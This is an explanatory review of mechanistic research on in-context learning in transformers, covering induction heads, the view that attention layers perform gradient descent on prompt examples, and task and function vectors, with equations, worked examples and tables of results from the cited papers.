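# Mechanistic research on in-context learning in transformers, 2022 to 2024

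## In-context learning and the induction-head explanation

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task better because of material in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set by training). *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) uses the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". The prompt doesn't state the task, but a large language model continues with "Yellow", following the pattern in the two examples, where each food is paired with its colour. Researchers noticed the ability in GPT-2, and it drew wide attention with GPT-3 in 2020 because changing the prompt could often replace further training.

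Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, have proposed three main accounts of in-context learning. One is that the model copies, by finding an earlier stretch of text that resembles the current one and repeating what came next. Another is that it runs a learning algorithm on the examples, and a third is that it compresses them into a single vector that represents the task. The copying account came first, and it is a nearly complete explanation of in-context learning in very small models.

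### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Much of the later research uses the description of this architecture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

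Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), and each layer adds its output to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a later layer can read what a much earlier one wrote. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

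A layer normally has attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Elhage and colleagues had much less success understanding MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so they concentrated on "attention-only" models, which have no MLPs.

An attention head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the current position i, and a key vector from the residual stream at each position j up to and including i. The dot product of query and key is a score, which one can write as

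score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ

where x is the residual stream and M combines the head's query and key matrices. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The head then adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ C xⱼ to the residual stream at i, where C is a second matrix. So M settles where the information comes from, and C settles what the head copies. A head "attends to" a token when its weight there is large.

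Researchers use ablation, activation patching and probes to find out what such a component does. Ablation disables a component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to an average, and the damage shows what depended on it. Activation patching inserts an internal value from one run of a model into another run. Hendel and colleagues, for example, take the vector at the last arrow of a prompt with examples and insert it into a run on a prompt without them. A probe is a small model, often a linear one, trained to read a given quantity from a network's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, so probing alone, unlike ablation and patching, does not count as causal evidence.

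### Two measures under one name

The term "in-context learning" covers two different quantities, and a later dispute over which attention heads matter most turns on the difference.

Few-shot accuracy is the share of correct answers a model gives after a few worked examples in the prompt. GPT-3 popularized this sense of in-context learning, and the apple-and-lime prompt is an example of it. The token-loss difference is a broader measure. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares how well a model predicts the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500, averaged over many texts, measures how much the intervening context helped. The two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but other choices led to the same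 conclusions.

This second measure has the advantage of not requiring a choice of task. Oddly, Olsson and colleagues found a token-loss difference of about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss under the natural logarithm) in nearly every model with more than one layer, from tiny two-layer networks to a model with 13 billion parameters. A difference of that size means that the model gives the right token roughly one and a half times as much probability at the later position, as a geometric average. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their lead within the first ten tokens, which come before the positions the measure compares. But performance on particular tasks, such as arithmetic, can change abruptly with model size, so a mechanism that explains the token-loss difference may not explain few-shot accuracy.

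### The induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues worked out from the weights of a two-layer attention-only model how it continues a repeated pattern. Take a text in which token A occurs, followed by B, then other material, then A again. Two attention heads in different layers together make B the likelier next token:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at B's position attends one place back and writes the identity of A into the residual stream there. B's position now carries a mark that A came just before it.
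2. In the second layer, at the second A, another head forms its query from the current token. Its keys come from the marks, not from the tokens that carry them. The query for A therefore matches the key at B's position, and the head attends to B.
3. The same head copies B into the residual stream at the second A, which raises B's logit.

The second of these two heads is the induction head. In the notation above, the previous-token head has shifted the key side by one place, so the score is approximately xᵢᵀ M xⱼ₋₁, where M gives high scores when the two tokens are the same. Ordinary one-layer models have no induction heads because a single head's score depends only on the current token and the token it might attend to, and B's position contains no information about the preceding A until an earlier head copies it there.

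The circuit carries out a rule rather than storing a table of which tokens tend to follow which, so it should work for any A and B. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, where the normal statistics of language don't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places.

The description is good but not exact. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the heads' attention in a two-layer model with idealised versions. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by ablating the first head. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches (and otherwise to the first token) recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two tokens in a row added another 10%. The textbook rule does not account for the remaining quarter. Olsson and colleagues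 also saw signs in GPT-2 of a second mechanism that does not rely on shifted keys, in which an earlier head fetches the position of the previous A and the induction head moves one place forward from it.

### The hypothesis and its evidence

In large models with MLPs, nobody could yet identify the circuit from the weights. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic therefore defined induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). They hypothesized that induction heads in large transformers might be "the mechanism for the actual majority of all in-context learning", but described their evidence as "preliminary and indirect". It came from following 34 models through training and running more than 50,000 ablations.

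The first evidence was timing. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rises from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a narrow window early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stays flat. Induction heads appear in the same window, as does a bump in the training loss, where the loss falls visibly faster than before or after. One-layer models show none of these changes. Changes in individual predictions are also consistent with the induction-head explanation. On the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, a model gets much better during the window at completing "Dursleys", which has occurred before, and worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because both earlier instances of "Mrs" preceded "Dursley".

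The timing does not rule out a common cause. Perhaps the window is when a model first combines heads across layers, and induction heads are only one of several results. The large models also had only about 15 snapshots across the whole training run, which makes a coincidence less surprising.

Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head can blend the key at a position with the key one place back:

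k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

The model learns the value of s, between 0 and 1, during training. The blend replaces the previous-token head, so one layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models improved suddenly, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and two-layer models did so earlier than usual. The hypothesis predicts this, but the result shows only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the improvement, and larger models might have additional ones.

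Ablation gave the strongest results. Olsson and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero while holding the attention patterns of all heads at their original values. In small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. Removing any one of most other heads increased the difference, apparently because ordinary prediction got worse and context could then help more. In small models with MLPs, the ablations show just as clearly that induction heads contribute to the difference. Whether they contribute most of it is harder to tell, since an MLP can combine the outputs of several heads, and removing one head can disrupt the MLP for reasons unrelated to that head's own role. The researchers ran no ablations on their full-scale models, where the compute needed for a complete set grows faster than model size.

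The other three arguments are less direct. The known circuit must help on repeated text, and two-layer attention-only models have no apparent good alternative to it. Some induction heads in a large model also perform more abstract tasks than copying. The measurements look similar across model sizes, with no visible point at which one mechanism might replace another.

Olsson and colleagues graded each argument as support for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

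| Evidence | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changed architecture | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Examples of abstract behaviour | None | None | Plausibility |
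| Analysis of the circuit | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Continuity across sizes | None | None | Analogy |

The evidence in the left-hand column is convincing if in-context learning means the token-loss difference. The hypothesis's main claim is in the right-hand column, where the evidence is mainly correlational. Olsson and colleagues themselves raise the most serious alternative, which is that large models have many more heads, so other mechanisms that combine heads across layers may form in the same window and together contribute more than induction does. They also consider their argument stronger for the jump than for the end of training, since much can change in a model while the token-loss difference stays constant.

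### Later work on how the heads form

Later studies have used toy settings to examine more closely how induction heads form. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on random Markov chains, sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. The models first treated all tokens as equally likely, then used how often each had occurred in the sequence, and then switched suddenly to how often each had followed the current token. They learned faster when plain frequencies in the training data carried no information, so the simpler solution may delay the better one. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, isolated the previous-token step in a single-layer model. As the amount of training data grows, this step appears abruptly with softmax attention but gradually with linear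 attention, which omits the softmax. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, found that the finished heads count exact matches but also draw on earlier contexts that agree with the current one at only some positions, with a weight that grows exponentially with the overlap. This helps when exact matches are rare, but the overlap still consists of identical tokens.

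### What literal copying leaves unexplained

An induction head that copied literally could not correctly complete "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". It would match the last arrow to the earlier ones and raise the logits of "Red" and "Green", the words that followed them. The correct answer, "Yellow", never appears in the prompt.

Olsson and colleagues reply that induction heads in large models can match and copy abstractly as well as literally. They call this "analogical sequence copying" and write it as [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* is similar to A, and B\* to B, in the model's internal representation. This would require little change to the circuit, because a head that compares vectors will match an English word with its French equivalent if earlier layers have already given the two words similar vectors.

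"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that match related text as well as exact repeats. When the same sentence appears in English, French and German, one head attends from each point in a later version to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next, adjusting for differences in word order. Another head works on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple snake: 2", where the first word is a month or a colour, the second is an animal or a fruit, and the digit depends on the combination. At the colon, about 65% of this head's attention goes to earlier lines with the same combination. Both heads also pass the test on repeated random tokens, so they meet the strict definition of an induction head.

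Neither example fully explains how a model could answer "Yellow". In the digit task, the head matches abstract patterns, but it only has to copy an answer that is already in the prompt. The translation head comes closer because the answer can be a word that has not yet appeared in the text. But its output does not always directly make the correct word more likely, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process it further. Similarity to "Red" and "Green" might lead a model to some colour, but choosing yellow also requires a fact about corn that the two examples do not contain. Olsson and colleagues could not reverse-engineer the abstract heads, and they offered them as a reason to find the hypothesis plausible, not as proof.

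## The view that transformers run a learning algorithm on the prompt

Literal copying also fails when the answer is a number that isn't in the prompt. For example, if the prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and then the input 3, the rule is to double, so the answer is 6. According to the second account of in-context learning, a transformer can solve such problems because its layers run a learning algorithm that fits a small model to the examples and applies it to the new input.

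Most of this research builds on an experiment by Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* They trained a GPT-2-style transformer, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, on linear regression problems rather than text. For each prompt, they drew a random weight vector w with 20 entries and several random inputs x, and computed each answer as y = wᵀx. The model had to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. Since w changed from prompt to prompt, the model could do well only by inferring w, or something equivalent, from the examples.

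The transformer came close to the best possible result. Twenty examples are just enough to determine w, so least squares, which chooses the w with the smallest squared error, makes no error with 20 or more. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of about 1. Memorization can't explain this, because even the best match among the 32 million weight vectors used in training would give an error of about 0.2. So the model has some general method for linear regression, but these results don't show which one.

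### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed a specific algorithm, the same one that engineers use to train neural networks. They started from a linear model y = Wx and its squared loss over N examples:

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

Gradient descent moves W in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. One step from a starting value W₀, with learning rate η, changes W by

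ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

A transformer can't change its weights while it reads a prompt, so the construction changes the data instead. The loss depends only on the gaps between Wxᵢ and yᵢ, so adding ΔW to W has the same effect on the loss as keeping W fixed and subtracting ΔWxᵢ from each target yᵢ. An attention layer can perform this subtraction because it adds its output to the residual stream.

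Suppose each example occupies one token, eᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the query is e = (x, −W₀x), whose second entry is the negative of the current prediction. The construction uses linear self-attention, so the raw scores serve as the weights. In the notation of the previous section, a head adds Σᵢ (eᵀMeᵢ) Ceᵢ to each token e. von Oswald and colleagues chose M so that the score is xᵀxᵢ, the dot product of the two inputs. They chose C so that it turns (xᵢ, yᵢ) into (0, (η/N)(W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)), the scaled error on that example. The sum is then (0, −ΔWx), and the query's second entry becomes −(W₀ + ΔW)x. The sum must exclude the query because the query's second entry is a prediction, not a target.

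The doubling problem shows that the two procedures agree. Let W₀ = 0 and η = 0.2. The initial errors are −2 and −4, so the first step is ΔW = −0.1 × (−2×1 − 4×2) = 1, and the prediction for an input of 3 becomes 3. The errors are now −1 and −2, so the second step is ΔW = −0.1 × (−1×1 − 2×2) = 0.5. W is then 1.5 and the prediction is 4.5. The true answer is 6, and each further step halves the remaining error.

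In the attention version, the first layer adds −0.1 × (2×3×1 + 4×3×2) = −3 to the query's second entry. It also changes each example's second entry to the target minus the model's current prediction. A second layer with the same weights then adds −0.1 × (1×3×1 + 2×3×2) = −1.5 to the query's second entry.

| | First example | Second example | Query | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) | 0 |
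| After one layer | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −3) | 3 |
| After two layers | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, −4.5) | 4.5 |

### Tests on trained layers

Training would not necessarily find such weights, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems and compared it with their hand-built layer. On 10,000 new problems, the two layers gave almost the same predictions, and those predictions responded in almost the same way to changes in the query.

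Two different algorithms can give the same outputs, so the researchers also compared the weights. After correcting for a harmless difference in scale, they averaged the trained and hand-built weights, and the averaged layer had the same loss as the other two. They also tested inputs larger than any in training. Gradient descent does badly on these because a learning rate tuned for small inputs overshoots on large ones, and the trained layer's loss rose in the same way. This shared failure is better evidence than agreement on ordinary problems, where any good method would give similar answers.

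The one-layer result is less surprising than it sounds. The Alignment Forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* points out that one gradient step on a linear model is itself a linear operation, so a linear layer that represents it is "almost a given". The match is worse with softmax, which real transformers use. A single softmax head could not reach the loss of one gradient step. Two heads came much closer because softmax is roughly a constant plus the score when scores are small, and subtracting one head from the other cancels the constant. The trained weights showed this cancellation, but some gap in the loss remained.

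### Why deeper models beat plain gradient descent

When von Oswald and colleagues trained models with several linear attention layers, the models generally did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Plain gradient descent does worse because the loss is usually steep in some directions and shallow in others. The learning rate has to be small enough for the steepest direction, which makes progress slow in the shallowest. The eigenvalues of XXᵀ, where the columns of X are the example inputs, measure the steepness in each direction.

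The trained layers also adjusted the inputs, replacing each xⱼ with

(I − γXXᵀ) xⱼ

This turns an eigenvalue λ into λ(1 − γλ)², which reduces large eigenvalues much more than small ones. With 25 examples, the eigenvalues ranged from about 0.1 to 7.7 across 10,000 problems. A trained two-layer model used γ = 0.099, which compresses that range to about 0.1 to 1.5, so a single learning rate suits all directions better. von Oswald and colleagues call gradient descent with this correction GD++. (The doubling problem has only one direction, so the correction would have nothing to even out.)

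A model that applied the same layer twice matched GD++ almost perfectly, and its weights could again be averaged with the constructed ones. A model with five different layers also matched, but GD++ then needed a separate η and γ for each layer, and averaging the weights raised the loss. The *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* post objects that GD++ adds free parameters to gradient descent, which researchers can adjust until the results fit. This objection is fair for the five-layer model but weaker for the two-layer one, where GD++ needs only two parameters and the trained weights also agree with the constructed ones.

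All of this assumes that x and y share a token, but a normal prompt puts them in separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them, a two-layer model learned to match one gradient step, not two. Just before the model's loss dropped, the first layer's output at each token came to depend on the neighbouring token. They interpret this as the first layer copying each x and its y into the same token, and the second layer then doing the gradient step. The previous-token head in the induction circuit does much the same copying. In the second layer, an induction head copies from the best match, whereas a gradient step adds up contributions from all the examples, some of them negative.

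### Least squares, ridge regression and the Bayesian reading

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, compared several candidate algorithms. They first proved that a transformer can carry out two of them. One is gradient descent, one example at a time, which needs vectors whose size grows in proportion to d, the number of entries in x. The other is ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights to the squared error and has an exact solution:

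w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the examples. The transformer can build up the inverse one example at a time with a standard update formula, but this construction needs vectors whose size grows with d². Setting λ to zero gives ordinary least squares.

They then trained 16-layer models on problems with d = 8. The squared difference between the models' predictions and those of least squares was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. A single gradient step or a nearest-neighbour rule matched the models' predictions much less well. With fewer than eight examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data. Least squares conventionally takes the smallest, and the models' predictions matched that choice.

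Bayesian statistics gives a reason to favour small weights, which were more likely because the training problems drew w from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the weights have variance τ² and the answers contain noise of variance σ², ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ² gives the prediction with the lowest expected error. Akyürek and colleagues varied both quantities, and this λ matched the transformer best each time. On the Bayesian reading, a model trained on many tasks learns to weigh the possible tasks by their prior probability and by how well they fit the examples. This describes the answer the model reaches but not how the model computes it.

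One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, although the fit was still poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. These results may be compatible with the finding that deep models run GD++, even though the two seem to conflict. Gradient descent that starts from zero and runs for long enough reaches the least-squares solution with the smallest norm, so one cannot tell from a deep model's predictions whether it got there by gradient steps.

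Akyürek and colleagues used probes to look for the steps. In models trained on problems with d = 4, a probe could recover Xᵀy (which is 10 in the doubling problem) from about layer 7 and the least-squares w from about layer 12. Both constructions compute them in this order. But nonlinear probes worked better than linear ones, so the models do not store these quantities in the simple form that the constructions use.

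### The claim about pretrained language models

The models so far learned from nothing but regression problems. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the larger claim that GPT models fine-tune themselves implicitly when they read examples. They dropped the softmax and wrote the output of an attention head as

(W₀ + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

where q is the query vector, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value vectors of the example tokens, and W₀ represents what the head would do without examples. A gradient step also changes a weight matrix by a sum of products, each made of an error and an input. Dai and colleagues therefore call the values "meta-gradients".

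Dai and colleagues' argument that GPT performs gradient descent has a weak step, because they do not show that GPT's value vectors are errors under any loss. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the value vector is the error on an example under a stated loss. If values did not have to be errors under some loss, every linear attention layer would count as performing gradient descent.

Dai and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples, in models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and on six classification tasks. Prompting corrected 86% of the answers that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger. The changes that the two methods made to attention outputs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, compared with zero for random changes. But they had restricted the fine-tuning to the key and value matrices, with one step per example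 in the order of the prompt. As the Alignment Forum post argues, the properties they list as common to both methods are ones they had built into the comparison. The overlap in correct answers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because prompting was so much more accurate that it would get most of those answers right anyway. On one sentiment task, the smaller model scored 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt.

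### Objections from real language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims. The weaker claim is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The constructions prove this, at least for linear regression. The stronger claim, which Shen and colleagues dispute, is that the equivalence holds for any weights that ordinary pretraining produces and for any well-defined task.

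The first objection concerns the training objective. Garg, Akyürek, von Oswald and their colleagues trained models on sequences of worked examples and then tested them on the same family of tasks. Language models learn from text that isn't arranged this way. The objection doesn't challenge the findings about regression models, but it means that those findings alone are not evidence about GPT or LLaMA.

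The second objection is that the constructed key and query matrices are far sparser than real ones. In a model with vectors as large as LLaMA's, more than 99.99% of their entries would be zero. This counts only against the literal matrices of the construction. Only the products of the matrices matter, as von Oswald and colleagues had already noted, and many dense pairs of matrices have the same product. A related objection, that nobody has explained how a network with fixed weights would adjust the construction's factor η/N to the number of examples in the prompt, is harder to answer.

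Changing the order of the examples is a more direct test. Full-batch gradient descent averages over all the examples, so its result doesn't depend on their order, but a language model's output does change when the examples in its prompt are shuffled. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of a news classification task in ten different orders. The model's output probabilities varied more across orders than they did after fine-tuning with any of three optimizers. This sensitivity rules out full-batch gradient descent as an exact description of what the model does. It is less decisive against versions that process one example at a time, such as Akyürek and colleagues' construction and Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning, because order affects their results too. The only evidence here against those versions is that the prompted model was more sensitive to order than the optimizers Shen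 and colleagues tried.

Shen and colleagues also compared prompting LLaMA-7B with fine-tuning either the whole model or the value matrix of one layer, using four classification tasks. Prompting differed from every kind of fine-tuning in accuracy, the ten most likely next tokens and the probabilities of those tokens. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On the news task, it reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512. Shen and colleagues describe the results with 512 examples as comparable to prompting with a few examples.

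These comparisons are the strongest evidence against Dai and colleagues' claim that prompting behaves like fine-tuning. They do not rule out gradient descent on a smaller model inside the network, because Shen and colleagues could not search every set of parameters, and a model that exists only in the activations might not correspond to any such set. Shen and colleagues also accept that the universal claim may be too strong, and that a version limited to certain tasks or numbers of examples might be more reasonable.

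### Next-token prediction on synthetic sequences

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, partly answer the objection about the training objective. They trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. In the simplest case each item was a vector, and the next one was that vector multiplied by a matrix, plus noise, with a new random matrix for every sequence. They describe the resulting models as mesa-optimizers, meaning trained models that run an optimization process which nobody designed, a possibility that already concerned alignment researchers.

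A single linear attention layer again learned one step of gradient descent almost exactly. Six-layer linear models were more complicated, but 16 numbers were enough to describe each head, instead of 3,200. Like GD++, these models reduced the error while correcting for its uneven steepness in different directions.

The researchers then studied standard transformers with softmax and MLPs. The first layer learned to combine neighbouring tokens, as in the induction circuit. The later attention layers behaved almost linearly, and when the vectors were large enough, replacing one of these layers with a linear version did little harm to performance. A model with k attention layers had nearly the same error as k steps of their theoretical algorithm. They had tuned the algorithm for accuracy, not to imitate the transformer, which largely addresses the concern that the match came from fitting free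 parameters. Even so, the evidence that standard models run this algorithm comes mainly from probes and matching error curves, neither of which is causal evidence.

The experiments also distinguish this account from the induction-head account. On these sequences, an induction head would predict a weighted average of the vectors that followed similar ones earlier. Close matches become rare as the vectors gain dimensions, so these predictions get worse, while least squares is hardly affected. The near-linear behaviour of the later layers also fits least squares, since picking a single best match depends on a sharply nonlinear softmax.

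So next-token prediction can produce a gradient-based learner. But the researchers generated every sequence from a hidden rule that least squares can recover, either directly or after a suitable transformation of the data, and ordinary text isn't guaranteed to follow such a rule. The objection therefore still stands, but it now concerns the training data rather than the training objective.

### Context as an implicit weight update

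Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, return to the idea that context acts like a change of weights, and make it exact even with softmax. Suppose an attention layer outputs a for the query alone and a + δ when the context is present, and the MLP that follows first multiplies its input by W. Define

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Changing the weights W by ΔW gives the same result without the context as the original weights give with it, so (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ), where a is the input to W without the context and δ is the change the context makes to that input. In a ten-layer transformer, the two computations agreed to within about 10⁻⁶.

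Shen and colleagues' objections do not affect this result, which holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones. If the order of the examples changes δ, ΔW changes too. But because the identity also holds for an untrained network, it cannot explain what training adds and is little help in understanding learning. ΔW also depends on the query, so the context does not produce a single updated model that could answer every question. Dherin and colleagues rewrite the successive updates as gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this step is algebraic, because any series of changes to W is gradient descent on some suitably chosen loss. They recover the squared loss only for linear attention with specially chosen weights. In transformers trained on regression, the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as those of real fine-tuning, but the gradient-descent account already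 worked well in that setting.

### Learning a task or recognizing it

Unlike most language prompts, regression prompts contain all the information needed for the answer. The Alignment Forum post gives the example of a prompt pairing France with Paris and England with London, then asking for the capital of Germany. No fitting procedure could derive "Berlin" from those pairs. As with the corn prompt, the examples only show what kind of answer should follow.

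The Bayesian reading can explain this more easily than gradient descent on the examples can. Xie and colleagues, as summarised by Shen and colleagues, proposed that a language model acquires many latent concepts in pretraining and uses the examples to infer which one applies. To explain why a few examples in a prompt can do as much as hundreds in fine-tuning, Shen and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may recognize the task and then rely on what it learned in pretraining. That would also explain the answer "Yellow" for corn. The examples would indicate that the task is to name a colour, and the colour would come from pretraining.

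## The view that the prompt is compressed into a task vector

If the examples in a prompt mainly tell a model which task to do, a single vector might be enough to hold that information. This is the third account of in-context learning. Hendel and colleagues divide the computation into two steps:

θ = A(S)

output = f(x; θ)

Here S is the set of examples and x is the query. The learning step A turns the examples into a vector θ that does not depend on the query. The rule-application step f then uses θ to answer the query, with no further access to the examples. In the corn prompt, θ would represent something like "name the colour".

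### Separating the two steps

In a normal run, every layer can attend to both the examples and the query, so the model could mix the two steps. Hendel and colleagues used two runs to keep them apart:

1. They replaced the query with a dummy, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", and recorded the hidden state at the last arrow after some layer L. This is the task vector θ, and it can't contain anything about corn.
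2. They ran the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrote the arrow's hidden state at layer L with θ. The later layers could still read "Corn" from its own position, but there were no examples to read.

They tried this in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, on 18 tasks such as giving the next letter, translating a word, forming a plural and naming a country's capital. An intermediate layer worked best in every model. With the vector in place, the models kept about 80 to 90% of their normal accuracy, compared with 10 to 20% without the vector or the examples. Vectors for the same task also clustered even when the examples and the dummy query changed, which suggests that they represent the task itself.

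The procedure removes the examples from the second run, so it doesn't show whether a model would ignore them if they were there. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave LLaMA examples of one task and patched in the vector for another. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. So the later layers rely mainly on the vector, at least for these three pairs.

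The task-vector account is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of von Oswald and colleagues' gradient-descent construction. In that construction, the vector at the query's token would include a prediction for that query, which would be wrong for a different query. But Hendel and colleagues do not explain how the model forms the vector from the examples or how it uses the vector, and they tested only simple tasks with one-token answers.

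### Function vectors

A hidden state combines everything that earlier layers have added at that position, so it doesn't show which components carry the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the information to particular attention heads. For each head h and task t, they first computed āₕ(t), the average of the head's output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrate the task.

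They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt kept its words and format but no longer showed a consistent rule. On such a prompt p̃, with correct answer y, they replaced the output of one head with its average and measured

effect(h) = P(y | p̃, with head h set to āₕ(t)) − P(y | p̃)

A head with a large effect must supply something about the task that the shuffled examples don't. Todd and colleagues averaged the effect over tasks and kept the highest-scoring heads, which are the function-vector heads. They used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of these heads:

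v(t) = Σₕ āₕ(t)

To test it, they added v(t) to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English-to-French translation.

| Model | Prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | Shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
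| Llama 2 70B | No examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures include only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector recovers. Selecting heads helped, since adding the average of the whole hidden state to GPT-J gave only 9.5% when the prompt had no examples.

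Function vectors also work in ordinary text. When Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J openings such as 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', it produced the antonym of x less than 3% of the time. Adding the antonym vector raised this to 46 to 68%, depending on the wording.

Two results suggest that a function vector triggers further computation and does not contain the answers itself. First, Todd and colleagues tested whether the vector just makes a class of words likelier, such as adjectives or capital cities, by building substitute vectors that favoured the same hundred most likely words as the originals. The substitute for the antonym task reached 4.8% accuracy, against 48.2% for the real vector, although the one for capitals kept more of its effect (58.1% against 83.2%). Second, the real vectors lost most of their effect when added in late layers.

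If the vectors represent tasks, arithmetic on them might produce new tasks. Given a list of countries, one can ask for the first item, the last item or the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues combined the vectors for these tasks to ask for the capital of the last:

v(last capital) = v(last item) + v(first capital) − v(first item)

In GPT-J, the combined vector produced the right capital 60% of the time without examples, compared with 32% for a prompt with ten examples. A vector combined the same way was only 6% accurate at translating the last word into French, compared with 45% with examples. Combined vectors beat the ten-example prompt on three of eight such tasks.

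Task vectors and function vectors are different objects, though papers often treat them together. Hendel and colleagues take the whole hidden state from one prompt and use it to replace the hidden state in another. Todd and colleagues average the contributions of selected heads over many prompts and add the result to the existing hidden state. When a task vector works, it shows that one position holds enough information to specify the task. A successful function vector also identifies the heads that put that information there.

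### Tasks that one vector cannot represent

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like a single example, blended from the examples in the prompt. In a transformer with linear attention, the blend consists of an input x̄ = Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ and an output ȳ = Σᵢ βᵢyᵢ, where the βᵢ are weights. A gradient step on this one example, starting from zero, gives a matrix proportional to

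W = ȳx̄ᵀ

This matrix has rank one, so all its outputs are multiples of one vector, ȳ. It fails on two-way tasks, such as switching letters between upper and lower case, which need both y = Wx and x = Wy. Both x and y must then be multiples of ȳ, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W again gives x = c²x, so c is 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore copy its input or reverse its sign, but it can't swap two unrelated vectors.

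Dong and colleagues found the predicted failure in LLaMA-7B. Task vectors were 91% accurate at uppercasing letters and 99% at lowercasing them. On prompts that mixed the two directions, the model scored 100% with ten examples but 55% with a task vector. With the vector, it gave the right letter but often in the wrong case. Task vectors worked for copying, as the theory predicts, and for antonyms, which Dong and colleagues treat as the sign-reversing case.

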